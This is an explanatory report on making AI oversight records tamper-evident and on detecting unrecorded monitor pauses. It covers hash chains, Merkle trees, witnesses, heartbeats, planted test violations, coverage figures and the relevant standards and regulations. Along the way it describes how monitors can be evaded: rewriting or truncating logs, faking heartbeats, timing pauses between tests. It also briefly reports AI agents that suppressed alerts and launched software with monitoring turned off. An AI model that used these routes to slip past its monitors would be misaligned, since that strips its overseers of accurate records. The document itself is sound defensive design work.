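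Slow approval can also reduce safety. While A's request waited three days, version 4.2 continued to miss some file deletions. B should therefore review requests to repair or improve a monitor first, and test the claimed improvement on stored violations before approving the pause.

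## Making later alteration of the record detectable

During the hypothetical six-hour monitoring pause, the agent deleted the archive at 11:20 on 14 April. When the company investigates in June, security manager B would look better if the trail showed the pause starting at 11:30 instead of 09:00. If B or an administrator can edit the trail without leaving a trace, investigators can place little trust in the April entries, however carefully they were made. Several techniques make such an edit detectable, and they differ mainly in whom they protect against: an outside intruder, a dishonest employee, an AI agent, or the company itself.

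### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function computes the digital fingerprints described earlier, also called hashes. They all have the same length, and the same text always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to its text unless the text is easy to guess. The function needs no password or key, so anyone can compute it.

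A hash chain applies the function to each entry together with the hash before it:

h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h_i is the resulting hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. In the program that Ojewale and colleagues published with their audit trail design, H is the standard function SHA-256 and the starting value is the word "GENESIS".

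The table shows four entries about the pause. Its hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash in the file | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 April, 16:20: B approves the pause | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14 April, 09:00: the monitor stops (edited to 11:30) | a94b | 51c7 |
| 3 | 14 April, 15:00: version 4.3 starts | 03d8 | b80a |
| 4 | 15 April, 12:00: B closes the change | e6f2 | 2d96 |

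A reviewer checks the file by recomputing every hash from the start. The edit to entry 2 changes its hash to 51c7, which doesn't match the a94b in the file. Since 51c7 goes into the next calculation, entries 3 and 4 no longer match either. The editor could replace a94b with 51c7, but entry 3 would still give b80a instead of the 03d8 in the file.

Real hashes have to be much longer than these. Four hexadecimal characters allow only 65,536 combinations, so an editor could try different wordings of entry 2 until one gave a94b. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results, which makes such a search infeasible.

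### Rewriting and truncation

An editor who controls the whole file can defeat the chain by recomputing and replacing all three hashes. The new file is a valid chain that records the monitor as having stopped at 11:30. The rewrite takes a fraction of a second, and an AI agent with write access could do it by running the trail's own software.

Truncation, or removing the last entries, is even easier because it requires no calculation. If the editor deletes entries 2 to 4, only entry 1 remains, and its hash, 7c1e, is still correct. It then appears that B approved a pause that never took place.

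A hash chain alone can't show whether entries have been removed from the end of the trail. Ojewale and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail since it was written. Their program's check reports how many events it examined and where it found the first mismatch, so for a file cut down to entry 1 it would report one event and no mismatch. The optional signatures in their design wouldn't help if they covered only individual entries, because the signature on entry 1 would still be valid.

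An outside anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries kept where the editor can't change it, would make the statement true. Suppose an outside auditor had received the message "4 entries, e6f2" on 15 April. Neither altered file would match it, because the rewritten one ends in 2d96 and the truncated one has only one entry. Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring a trail to an outside timestamping or transparency service, but only as an option for strengthening it, and their description of the program doesn't include an anchor.

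An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the company sent it. If the auditor's latest message was "1 entry, 7c1e", from the evening of 13 April, the truncated file would match it. Change records are few, so the company could send a new anchor after every entry. It should also send one at fixed times, even when there are no new entries, so that the auditor can tell a quiet week from a broken connection.

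### Write-once storage and the SEC's rule

The oldest remedy is to keep the record on a medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a recordable disc or paper. In their 1998 paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey recall that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They point out that cryptographic methods can reveal that entries were deleted but cannot prevent the deletion, whereas a write-once medium preserves the entries.

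Someone can still lose a write-once disc, or destroy it and replace it with one that records a different history. Many commercial write-once products offer weaker protection because they use ordinary hard disks with software that refuses changes. An insider with full access to the machine may be able to bypass that software.

Rule 17a-4 of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require brokers that kept their records electronically to use write-once storage. In October 2022 the SEC amended the rule to let brokers instead use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* explains that the old requirement dated from 1997, when it meant burning a CD, and that technology had since changed. The SEC expected the audit-trail option to let many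 brokers keep records in the systems they already use for business.

The SEC's electronic recordkeeping rule binds brokers, and dealers in certain swaps, but not AI developers. According to Goodwin's *SEC Revamps Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements; "Audit Trail" Alternative Replaces "WORM" Format* (2022), a firm's audit trail must let it re-create the original record and any interim versions if someone alters, overwrites or erases it, which goes further than revealing the change. The SEC published the rule on 3 November 2022. According to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022), brokers had six months from publication to comply and the swap dealers had twelve, so both periods ended in 2023.

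The alternative is a useful precedent because it requires a firm to be able to produce the original text, which a hash chain does not preserve. A reviewer who finds a mismatch at entry 2 can tell that somebody changed the text, but not that it used to say 09:00. Under the alternative, a broker would have to produce both versions. However, this depends on the firm's own system detecting every modification, and an administrator with access to the underlying storage might be able to bypass that system. An AI developer could combine the two approaches by keeping every version of a change record and adding each version to the chain as a new entry.

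### Signatures and keys that the machine erases

A digital signature uses two related keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. If the trail's software signs every hash, an editor without the private key can no longer replace a94b with 51c7, because the new hash would need a new signature.

The reviewer must get the public key from somewhere other than the trail. Otherwise, a forger could sign a false history with a new key and put the matching public key beside it. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) refuses to trust a key just because it comes with the record, as does Abak, whose AIREP record format separates decisions from their execution.

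Signatures don't protect the record from anyone who holds the private key. The company can rewrite the record and sign the new version at any time, and an intruder who copies the key from the logging machine in June can sign entries dated April.

Schneier and Kelsey designed a defence against that intruder. It relies on a secret key that changes after every entry. In slightly simplified form, it works like this:

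1. The logging machine and a trusted machine somewhere else agree on a secret first key, A_1.
2. When the logging machine writes entry 1, it uses A_1 to compute an authentication code, which is like a hash except that nobody can compute it without the key. The code covers the chain up to that point.
3. The machine computes the next key by hashing the current one, A_2 = H(A_1), and permanently erases A_1.
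4. It uses A_2 for entry 2, replaces it with A_3, and so on.

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine at noon on 14 April, after entry 2. The intruder finds the key A_3 but can't run the hash function backwards to get A_2, so any change to entry 2 would leave that entry with the wrong code. Computer scientists call this property forward security. The trusted machine still has A_1, so it can compute every later key and check every code.

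An intruder can still delete entries. Schneier and Kelsey's method reveals this when the log closes, because the last entry must be a closing message with a valid code, and an intruder who has removed entries can't create one at an earlier position. Until then, a log missing its latest entries might look like one that hasn't received new ones. Some later systems have this weakness. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on one called KennyLoggings, which stores its codes unencrypted next to the entries. The attacker deletes the recent entries and presents an old code as the current one.

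The logging system Nitro keeps in memory a code computed from all entries so far, and overwrites it whenever a new entry arrives. It occasionally saves an encrypted copy to disk. An intruder who deletes the latest entries therefore can't recover an older code that matches the shortened log.

None of this protects entries written after the takeover, when, as Schneier and Kelsey point out, the machine will write whatever the attacker wants. An intruder who takes over before the machine has erased the current key can also alter the entry just written. If the company also runs the trusted machine, anyone who controls that machine can start from A_1 and rewrite the whole log with valid codes.

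For change records, a developer may not need such elaborate keys. Schneier and Kelsey were writing about machines with unreliable connections, such as electronic wallets, and said that the problem disappears if a machine can send every entry to the trusted one as it is written. A company with 100 oversight changes a month could easily do that. Changing keys are more useful for the agents' activity logs, which may be too large to copy elsewhere immediately. In either case, the protection depends on who controls the trusted machine.

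### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the party keeping the log may be dishonest from the beginning, so it must regularly prove its good behaviour to outside auditors. This model fits a review of an AI developer better than one in which the only enemy is an intruder.

Checking one old entry in a hash chain can take a lot of data, because an auditor who holds an anchor has to recompute every link between the anchor and the entry. Crosby and Wallach calculate that checking a random event in a log of 80 million events could require an 800 MB extract, compared with about 3 KB in their design.

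The design arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash combines the two below it. This is a tree for eight change records:

```
                  root
             /            \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
    1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
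```

The letters a to h are the hashes of the eight records. The next level hashes them in pairs, starting with ab = H(a, b), and so on up to the root, H(abcd, efgh). Changing any record changes every hash on the path above it, including the root, so the root can serve as the anchor for all eight.

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the company gives the reviewer the record and three hashes: d, ab and efgh. The reviewer then does four calculations:

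1. Hash record 3 to get c.
2. Combine c with d to get cd.
3. Combine ab with cd to get abcd.
4. Combine abcd with efgh to get the root.

If the result equals the root in the anchor, record 3 was in the tree when the company sent that anchor. This is an inclusion proof. It needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Three levels hold 8 records and twenty hold 1,048,576, so a proof for one record in a million needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

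A consistency proof shows that the company has only added records since an earlier anchor. Suppose the auditor received the root H(abcd, ef) when the trail had six records. For the present tree, the company supplies abcd, ef and gh. The auditor combines the first two and checks the result against the old root, then combines all three and checks that result against the new one. If somebody had altered record 2 in between, abcd would have changed, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

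The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), an experimental internet specification, gives the exact calculations. A consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most log2(n) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up, so a million entries need at most 21. The specification also requires one prefix byte when hashing an entry and a different one when combining two hashes, so that nobody can pass off an internal hash such as ab as an entry.

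At 100 changes a month, a developer would need more than 800 years to accumulate a million change records. A reviewer could simply read the developer's whole trail, so compact proofs matter more for activity logs. But an inclusion proof is useful even for a trail of eight records, because the company can show an outside reviewer record 3 and prove that it belongs to the trail without disclosing the text of the other seven.

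Abak warns that a hash can still reveal guessable content, because others can test their guesses against it. If record 4 contains only "maintenance, approved", the reviewer could hash that phrase and compare the result with d. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company stores the number with the record.

### Witnesses

A dishonest company could keep two trees, showing one to a regulator and another, with the pause starting at 11:30, to its outside auditor. Each tree would pass every check against the roots its audience had received. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log could get around their checks this way, and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party unless some other mechanism addresses this problem.

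Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the log's owner publish each root where everyone can find it. They also stress that somebody has to check, because an owner who knows that nobody will ever audit a particular root can tamper with whatever that root covers.

A witness does this job continuously. It is an outside party that keeps signed roots of the trail, and it might work with the company like this:

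1. After each change record, the company sends the witness the new root, the number of records, and a consistency proof from the previous root.
2. The witness checks the proof. If it fails, the witness refuses to sign and keeps the evidence.
3. If it succeeds, the witness signs the root, the number of records and the time, and stores a copy.
4. A reviewer later gets the latest signed root directly from the witness and compares it with the trail.

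The witness never needs to read a record, so the company doesn't have to trust it with secrets. But if the company wipes the whole trail, the witness can prove that 212 records existed but not what was in them. The company therefore also needs a copy, encrypted if necessary, in storage that its own administrators can't erase.

Abak notes that a witness that is compromised or colludes with the company can sign two conflicting histories. Using several witnesses makes this harder, but how much harder depends on how many must sign. If two signatures out of three are enough, one dishonest witness could sign both versions while each honest witness signs the version it was shown. If three out of four are required, any two groups of signers share at least two members, so the company would need two dishonest witnesses.

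Under AIREP, a separate key is also not enough for a witness to count as independent, since one organisation can hold many keys. The reviewer must decide in advance which witnesses to accept. A subsidiary would be a poor witness for an AI developer. Two competing developers could witness each other's trails, much as Schneier and Kelsey suggest that logging machines enter each other's hashes in their own logs. Competitors have little reason to cover for each other, although both may not want the public to hear about problems.

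To make issuers log every certificate, Certificate Transparency also proposes that browsers eventually reject any that aren't logged. A developer's deployment system could likewise prevent anyone from pausing a monitor until a witness had signed a root that included the change record. Nobody could then use that system to pause a monitor first and decide later whether to record the pause. Emergency pauses would need an exception in case the witness was unavailable, and the time of the late signature would show how long the record had gone unsigned.

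### What recent systems cost

Three recent designs give some idea of the price of these protections. They protect different things, so the measurements in the table don't allow a ranking:

| System | Test conditions | Measured results | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro (2025) | Virtual machines with 36 logical processor cores; 68 types of system call; seven stress tests, each run 30 times | 0–2.17% of log data lost, against 31–98% for an earlier system, QuickLog2; 10 to 25 times less slowdown | An intruder who wipes the disk; entries written after the takeover |
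| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (2026) | One Apple M4 Pro computer; four workers; 2,048-byte prompts; 20 repetitions | 27,193 records a second if a crash may lose some; about 242 if each must reach the disk first | Return to an older valid copy; two conflicting histories; actions that bypass the system |
| AIREP (2026) | Software tests of whether programs create and check records correctly | No measurements of speed or storage | Truth of the records; dishonest witnesses |

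Nitro records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file. In tests against two known attacks, run 20 times each, it detected the tampering every time and correctly identified which entries were still intact. This result assumes that the auditor shares a secret with the machine beforehand and analyses the log on a separate, trusted machine, and that the intruder cannot read the secret before gaining full control.

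A loss of 2.17% under extreme load is a big improvement for an activity log, but it would be unacceptable for change records, where a single missing entry might be important. An optional version, Nitro-R, also discards repeated events before protecting them. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues recommend the ordinary version when log integrity is especially important, as in finance or government. Their advice seems right for oversight changes too, since two identical pauses a second apart could be evidence of a fault.

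RuntimeGuard-AI V2 addresses when a system may tell the caller that a record exists, which the other two do not. When a program writes to a file, the operating system often holds the data in memory before writing it to disk. If the deployment program receives the answer "saved" and stops the monitor, but the server holding the trail crashes before the record reaches the disk, the monitor is off and the record is lost. Beshane shows that no system can promise both that a record will survive a crash and that the caller won't have to wait for storage.

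His system lets the caller choose whether to wait for a record to be written to storage. It returns a signed receipt that marks the record as durable only after the computer reports that the write is complete. In the test, waiting raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Much of that was queuing, because the system writes records one at a time. With a single worker, the delay was about 4 milliseconds. If a write fails, the system stops accepting records instead of skipping a number, because a reviewer couldn't tell a skipped number from a deleted record.

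A hundredfold drop in speed is a serious problem for an AI system that makes thousands of decisions a second, but a company making 100 oversight changes a month, at 16 milliseconds each, would wait only 1.6 seconds a month in total. The rule "refuse if the change record cannot be saved" in the approval procedure should therefore mean saved to disk, and preferably on a second machine as well, since the receipt doesn't protect against a disk that fails later.

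Engineer C can also keep the receipt and later use it to demand that the company produce the matching record and its inclusion proof. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 gathers records into signed Merkle trees for this purpose, and took 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree of 100,000 records. Records between two trees have less protection, and Beshane accepts that without an outside witness the company could suppress some of them or maintain two histories. The tests also used only one computer and one simple rule for deciding whether to allow a request, so they provide little evidence of how the system would work in a large organisation.

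AIREP is more a format than a finished logging system. Its most useful contribution here is Abak's three levels for describing what a reviewer has established about a record. A record at the Core level has a valid structure and matching hashes, which an attacker could fabricate from scratch. At the Authenticated level, it also has a signature from a key that the reviewer independently accepts. At the Witnessed level, an accepted witness has recently signed the latest hash and the length of the chain, which exposes truncation up to that point. A trail with only a hash chain would stay at the Core level.

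If the reviewer lacks the information for a check, AIREP reports the result as withheld rather than as a pass or a failure. An outside programmer wrote a separate checking program, which matched 17 of 18 expected results. Abak attributes the mismatch to a mistake in the expected results. Nobody outside the project has yet produced records in the current version and had another outsider's program check them, so it is too early to tell whether different companies' trails would work together.

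### False entries and missing entries

These techniques protect only what somebody entered. In the aider experiment, the hash chain verified even though the record was false, and signatures and witnesses would have preserved that record just as well. Abak's format requires each record to list what it covers and what it doesn't, but whoever writes the record also writes that list, so the list could be wrong too.

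Kelsey wrote in a 2006 message that the logging method he had designed with Schneier works only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes the logs (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*). An AI agent that controls the software that writes change records could therefore enter a false one without breaking any cryptography.

The techniques also cannot reveal a change that nobody recorded. If the company paused its monitor nine times and recorded eight of the pauses, the witness would correctly confirm that the trail had eight records. To find the ninth pause, a reviewer would need evidence from outside the trail, such as the times when the monitor received data.

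## Finding changes that nobody recorded

Suppose the ninth pause ran from 01:00 to 01:40 on 22 May, and nobody requested, approved or recorded it. The audit trail would not show the pause, but for those 40 minutes the monitor sent no messages, read none of the agents' tool calls, and would not have reacted to a violation. A developer can check for each of these signs automatically.

### "Still running" signals

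A monitor can send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals to a separate program that raises an alarm if the messages stop. This detects both crashes and deliberate stops without anyone having to report them. If the monitor had sent one heartbeat a minute, about 40 would have been missing on 22 May. The company would then have searched the trail for an approved pause at that time and found none.

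Networks sometimes lose messages. If 1% of the 1,440 daily signals went missing at random, sounding an alarm after every miss would cause about 14 false alarms a day. Waiting for three misses in a row would reduce this to about one every two years.

Waiting also lets short gaps pass unnoticed. Suppose signals are due at 0, 60, 120 and 180 seconds:

- If the monitor stops just after sending the signal at 0, it misses those at 60 and 120. If it is back in time for the one at 180, it has missed only two and there is no alarm. The longest unnoticed gap is therefore just under 180 seconds.
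- If the monitor stops just before 60 and returns just after 180, it misses three signals in little more than 120 seconds, and the alarm sounds.

With a signal every minute and an alarm after three misses in a row, gaps of up to two minutes never raise an alarm, gaps of two to three minutes may, and longer gaps always do. The longest gap that can go unnoticed is just under the interval between signals multiplied by the number of misses that triggers an alarm. Sending signals every 10 seconds would reduce it to just under 30 seconds, which is still long enough for an agent to delete an archive.

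Short gaps can also add up. A monitor that ran for one second in every three minutes, just long enough to send its signal, would never miss three signals in a row. Over six hours it would monitor the agents for two minutes in total. To catch this, the detector should also count missed signals over the whole day, since two out of every three would be missing.

A heartbeat doesn't show that the monitor is doing its job. ITU Online's *Non-Reporting Devices In SIEM*, a training article on security monitoring, distinguishes devices that are offline from those that are running but silent, such as a server that may be unable to forward its logs because of a certificate problem. An AI monitor could likewise send every heartbeat while receiving no data. Each heartbeat should therefore include the number of tool calls the monitor has read since the previous heartbeat, so that the detector can compare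 it with the number the agents made.

### Sequence numbers

If the software that runs the model assigns a sequential number to every tool call, the detector can identify exactly which calls the monitor missed. Suppose the last call the monitor read before 01:00 on 22 May was number 5,200 and the first one it read after 01:40 was number 9,800. The monitor missed the 4,599 calls in between, and the company can look them up in the activity log. Unlike a heartbeat, this method can detect a single lost call.

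The source has to assign the numbers. If the monitor numbered the calls as it read them, the first one after the pause would be number 5,201 and the series would have no gap. A counter that restarts at 1 after a crash causes a similar problem, so each series needs its own identifier.

Missing calls at the end of a series go unnoticed until another call arrives. The source can solve this by regularly sending its latest number. Sequence numbers can't reveal calls that were never numbered, such as those from an agent running on a server outside the system, or show whether the monitor rated calls correctly. In September, OpenAI's monitor rated some serious cases as minor, which could have happened without any numbers missing.

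### Planted violations

A harmless test event checks more of the system. The detector makes a test agent do something forbidden but safe, such as trying to open a dummy password file, and waits for the alert to reach the security team. If no alert arrives, some part of the route has failed, even if the heartbeats and sequence numbers look normal. In one of OpenAI's October cases, the monitor kept recording its findings after an agent had suppressed the alerts. A test event that should have triggered an alert would have exposed the suppression.

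How often to test depends on how short a gap the company wants to find. A test every 30 minutes would always catch a 40-minute pause but only a third of 10-minute pauses. Someone who knew the schedule could pause the monitor between tests. Completely random tests, averaging one every 30 minutes, would prevent this but miss a 40-minute pause about 26% of the time. One test at a random moment in each half-hour is a reasonable compromise, since any gap of an hour or more must contain at least one test.

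Each test also covers only one session and one kind of violation. If 50 of the 500 agents have lost their monitoring, a test in a randomly chosen session has a 10% chance of finding the problem, and it would take 22 tests to reach a 90% chance. A monitor that catches an attempt to open a password file may still miss a slow theft of data. If the test is always the same, an engineer or an agent could disable every monitoring rule except the one being tested.

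The payment card industry recommends a similar but less frequent test. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, requires companies to run simulated attacks at least once a year and after any significant change. Its guidance suggests that companies consider using these attacks to test whether their logging and detection work. A yearly test would almost certainly miss a 40-minute pause, but human testers may find weaknesses that nobody thought to write an automated test for.

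### Comparing the actual and approved configurations

Some oversight changes last for months without interrupting anything. To find these, the company can start from a configuration that somebody has checked, apply every approved change in order, and compare the result with the monitor's actual settings. In this invented comparison, two settings don't match:

| Setting | Expected from approved changes | Actual |
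|---|---|---|
| Monitor version | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Agents covered | 500 | 470 |
| Risk score that triggers an alert | 6 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Destination of alerts | Security team | Archive folder |

Either somebody made two changes without approval, or the approved changes never reached the audit trail. The comparison also reveals an approved restoration that never took effect.

A comparison at midnight would miss the pause of 22 May because the monitor was running normally before and after it. Even an hourly comparison would miss the pause if run at five minutes to the hour. An error in the starting configuration would also persist, since every later comparison would treat it as correct.

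The comparison can only cover what the company knows about. If an agent launches new software with monitoring off, as several did at OpenAI, the monitor's settings stay the same. So the company needs a list of everything running, compiled from a source that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as computing bills or network traffic. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's guidance, simulated attacks from inside a network also help a company discover where its change control failed, because they turn up systems it didn't know it had.

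### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of agent-hours that the company actually monitored:

coverage = monitored agent-hours / total agent-hours

An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. The six-hour pause in monitoring 500 agents on 14 April left 3,000 agent-hours unmonitored. The percentage depends heavily on the period, as the table shows. The table assumes that all 500 agents ran day and night and that there were no other gaps in monitoring.

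| Period | Total agent-hours | Monitored agent-hours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause itself | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 14 April | 12,000 | 9,000 | 75% |
| April | 360,000 | 357,000 | 99.2% |
| The whole year | 4,380,000 | 4,377,000 | 99.9% |

A company could truthfully report 99.9% coverage for the year without mentioning that nothing monitored its agents for six hours. It should therefore publish the number of gaps and the length of the longest one next to the percentage. The unrecorded 40-minute pause would lower May's coverage by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the percentage is a poor way to find such pauses.

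The total has to include agents that aren't on the monitor's list. If 20 unlisted agents also ran all day on 14 April, the correct total would be 12,480 agent-hours and coverage would be 72%. A company that took its total from the monitor's list would still report 75%.

Monitoring saved logs afterwards needs a separate coverage figure. Version 4.3 read the logs from the pause by noon the next day, so the company eventually checked all of the day's activity, but it could have stopped an agent in time during only 75% of the agent-hours. Sampling also lowers coverage, so a monitor that runs continuously but reads one session in ten has coverage of about 10%.

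### Security standards on stopped logs

Three security standards directly cover cases where logging stops: the Common Criteria, PCI DSS, and SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems.

| Provision | What it requires | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria FAU_GEN.1 (2022 edition) | The product can record the start-up and shutdown of its audit functions | Makers of products whose security specification includes it |
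| PCI DSS 10.2.1.6 (version 4.0.1) | Logs capture every start, stop and pause of logging | Organisations that handle payment card data |
| PCI DSS 10.7 (version 4.0.1) | The organisation detects failures of critical controls, responds promptly, and documents them | The same organisations |
| SP 800-53 AU-5 (revision 5) | The system alerts named staff within a set time if logging fails, and takes any further action the organisation has specified | US federal agencies, including for systems that contractors run for them |

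None of these provisions applies specifically to an AI developer's agent monitors. A developer that takes card payments may have to follow PCI DSS, but only for systems connected with those payments.

Under FAU_GEN.1, each entry must include the date and time, the type of event, its outcome, and who or what caused it, where applicable. A related provision of the Common Criteria recommends recording any change to the audit settings while the log is running, which would include narrowing what is logged without stopping the log. The Common Criteria are less strict about full disks. Depending on its specification, a product may ignore new events, block the activities that would cause them, or overwrite the oldest entries. A buyer should check which it does, because a product that ignores new events could meet the requirement and still have a coverage gap.

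A log that starts too late also leaves a gap. Under a US defence requirement reproduced in STIG Viewer's *General Purpose Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2022), operating systems must begin auditing at start-up, because the actions of some early processes may otherwise go unrecorded. An AI developer could similarly wait to start any agents until their monitor is receiving data.

PCI DSS requires audit logs to record when they are stopped or paused, because people who plan to misuse a system often turn off its log first. WithPCI's *Audit logs capture all initialization, stopping, or pausing of the audit logs*, which reproduces the requirement, adds that the start of a new log may be a sign that somebody disabled the old one.

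Logs can stop without recording that they stopped, so Requirement 10.7 makes organisations look for failures. WithPCI's *Failures of critical security control systems are detected, alerted, and addressed promptly* lists the controls the requirement covers, including audit logs, the mechanisms for reviewing them, and automated security tests. The current version of the requirement has applied to every organisation under the standard since 31 March 2025. Assessors have to read the policy, observe the detection process and interview staff.

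After a failure, the organisation must document when it started and ended, what caused it, and what repairs are needed. According to WithPCI's *Failures of any critical security control systems are responded to promptly*, the organisation must also deal with any security problems that arose during the failure and prevent the cause from recurring. Of the three standards, this one comes closest to a change record for an unplanned gap. An AI developer could adopt it almost word for word, adding which agents were affected and what they did while unmonitored.

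Under AU-5, the organisation decides whom to alert, how quickly, and what else to do. An optional addition, reproduced by ATO Pathways, calls for shutting down or restricting the system when logging fails, unless another way of logging is available. The same site lists a technical rule that a central log server must immediately alert an administrator if it loses contact with any device it covers. This works as a heartbeat check, with the alarm raised on a different machine from the one whose log may have failed.

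### Why the United States replaced its 2021 logging rule

American federal agencies have already tried to deal with missing logs by collecting more. According to Federal News Network, several lacked the logs they needed to investigate the SolarWinds breach, a large espionage campaign discovered in 2020. The White House budget office, OMB, responded in 2021 with memorandum M-21-31. Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* explains that the memorandum required agencies to keep certain logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage.

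Congress's audit office found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for reaching the rule's third level of maturity, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical problems and limits on sharing threat information.

In May 2026 OMB rescinded the rule in memorandum M-26-14. OMB said the rule had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

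An AI developer could reasonably apply the shorter periods to routine activity logs, but would have little reason to apply them to change records. A hundred change records a month take up almost no space, and someone may need them years later. The same goes for the activity logs linked to them, which the invented record already exempts from routine deletion.

M-26-14 doesn't explicitly require agencies to detect or explain a stopped log. Its nearest equivalent is a check of log coverage against an equipment inventory. To reach the "Advanced" level, an agency must list at least 90% of a system's equipment and have searchable, retrievable logs for at least 90% of what it has listed. An agency could therefore reach that level with usable logs for only 81% of the system's equipment. Because the check counts devices rather than hours of logging, it is better at finding a server that has never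 sent logs than one that stopped sending them for an afternoon.

CISA's Logging Reference Architecture addresses logging failures more directly than the memorandum does. One of its checklists covers whether an agency can detect that its logging has degraded, according to Help Net Security. CISA also wants agencies to treat logging infrastructure as "a security-critical capability", because a compromise of it can leave them unable to detect an attack.

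*CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), a vendor's summary of the architecture, describes several ways in which a connected log source can still fail. Events may arrive late or lack fields, the software that interprets them may become outdated, or the data may be stored where nobody can search it. CISA recommends building checks into the pipeline so that staff find these faults before an incident reveals them. The architecture also calls for logs of AI agents' decisions, actions, system prompts and outputs, with enough context to recognise when someone has bypassed a guardrail.

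These rules apply to federal agencies, not AI developers, though M-26-14 also covers systems that companies operate for an agency. It excludes national security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems. Agencies had to submit their logging plans by 18 November 2026 and must reach the Advanced level by July 2027, so it is too early to know whether the new approach finds more failures than the old one.

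### Separate owners and credentials

If one administrator controls both the monitor and the detector, that person can turn off the detector at 00:59, stop the monitor at 01:00, and restore both at 01:40. An accident could also disable both if they share a server, a login system or a deployment program. The detector therefore needs its own machine and credentials, and an owner outside the monitoring team. PCI DSS similarly requires anyone who tests systems with simulated attacks to be organisationally independent, but allows the tester to be an employee.

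The detector should have permission to read the monitor's settings and plant test events, but not to change the monitor. Neither the engineers who maintain the monitor nor any AI agent should be able to log in to the detector.

Separate credentials don't prevent someone from faking a heartbeat. If the message contains only "OK", an engineer or an agent could stop the monitor and run a short program that keeps sending it. Signing the messages doesn't help if the signing key is on the same machine as the monitor. A response to a planted violation is harder to fake because the forger doesn't know when the violation will come or what it will look like.

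The detector can fail too, so it also needs to be checked. Two detectors can check each other as well as the monitor. If each is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. In practice, their failures may be related, because they may share a power supply, a network, or a manager with authority over both. A third detector inside the company would probably share many of these weaknesses.

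An outside party is more independent. The detectors could send an hourly message listing any gaps they found to the witness that signs the trail's fingerprints, and the witness could contact a named person at the company if the message didn't arrive. The witness would send a signed reply each time, so the company would notice if the witness stopped working. A long gap could then stay hidden only if the detectors missed it, or if both organisations failed or colluded. It is reasonable to stop there for most monitors, because another layer would help only in those unusual cases, and an unlisted agent could escape every layer.

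For agents that could do serious damage within minutes, the software that runs the model could also require the detector's signal, so that the agents stop if the detector fails.

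## What laws, codes and official guidance require

The security standards on what to do when logging stops offer AI developers a model, though they were not written for AI monitors. Rules written specifically for AI come closer to requiring change records, but none of the main ones expressly requires a developer to record that it paused a monitor, why it did so and who approved it. A reviewer would have to reconstruct the pause from records that the rules require for other purposes.

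### System logs under the EU AI Act

The detailed logging requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and helping the police, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people notice when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, and help its provider and users monitor how it works in practice.

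Article 12 covers the system's own events. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants and a separate monitor checks the rankings for discrimination. If an engineer switches off the monitor for a week, the tool can keep logging every ranking, and its log will look complete. A lawyer could argue that the shutdown is relevant to noticing a danger, especially if the monitor is part of the product. But Article 12 doesn't mention monitors, approvers or reasons. Its most specific list applies to systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other features. The list covers the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match, and the people who verified the result, but not whether a safeguard was running.

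Three other provisions set retention periods:

- Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it.
- Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work.
- Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

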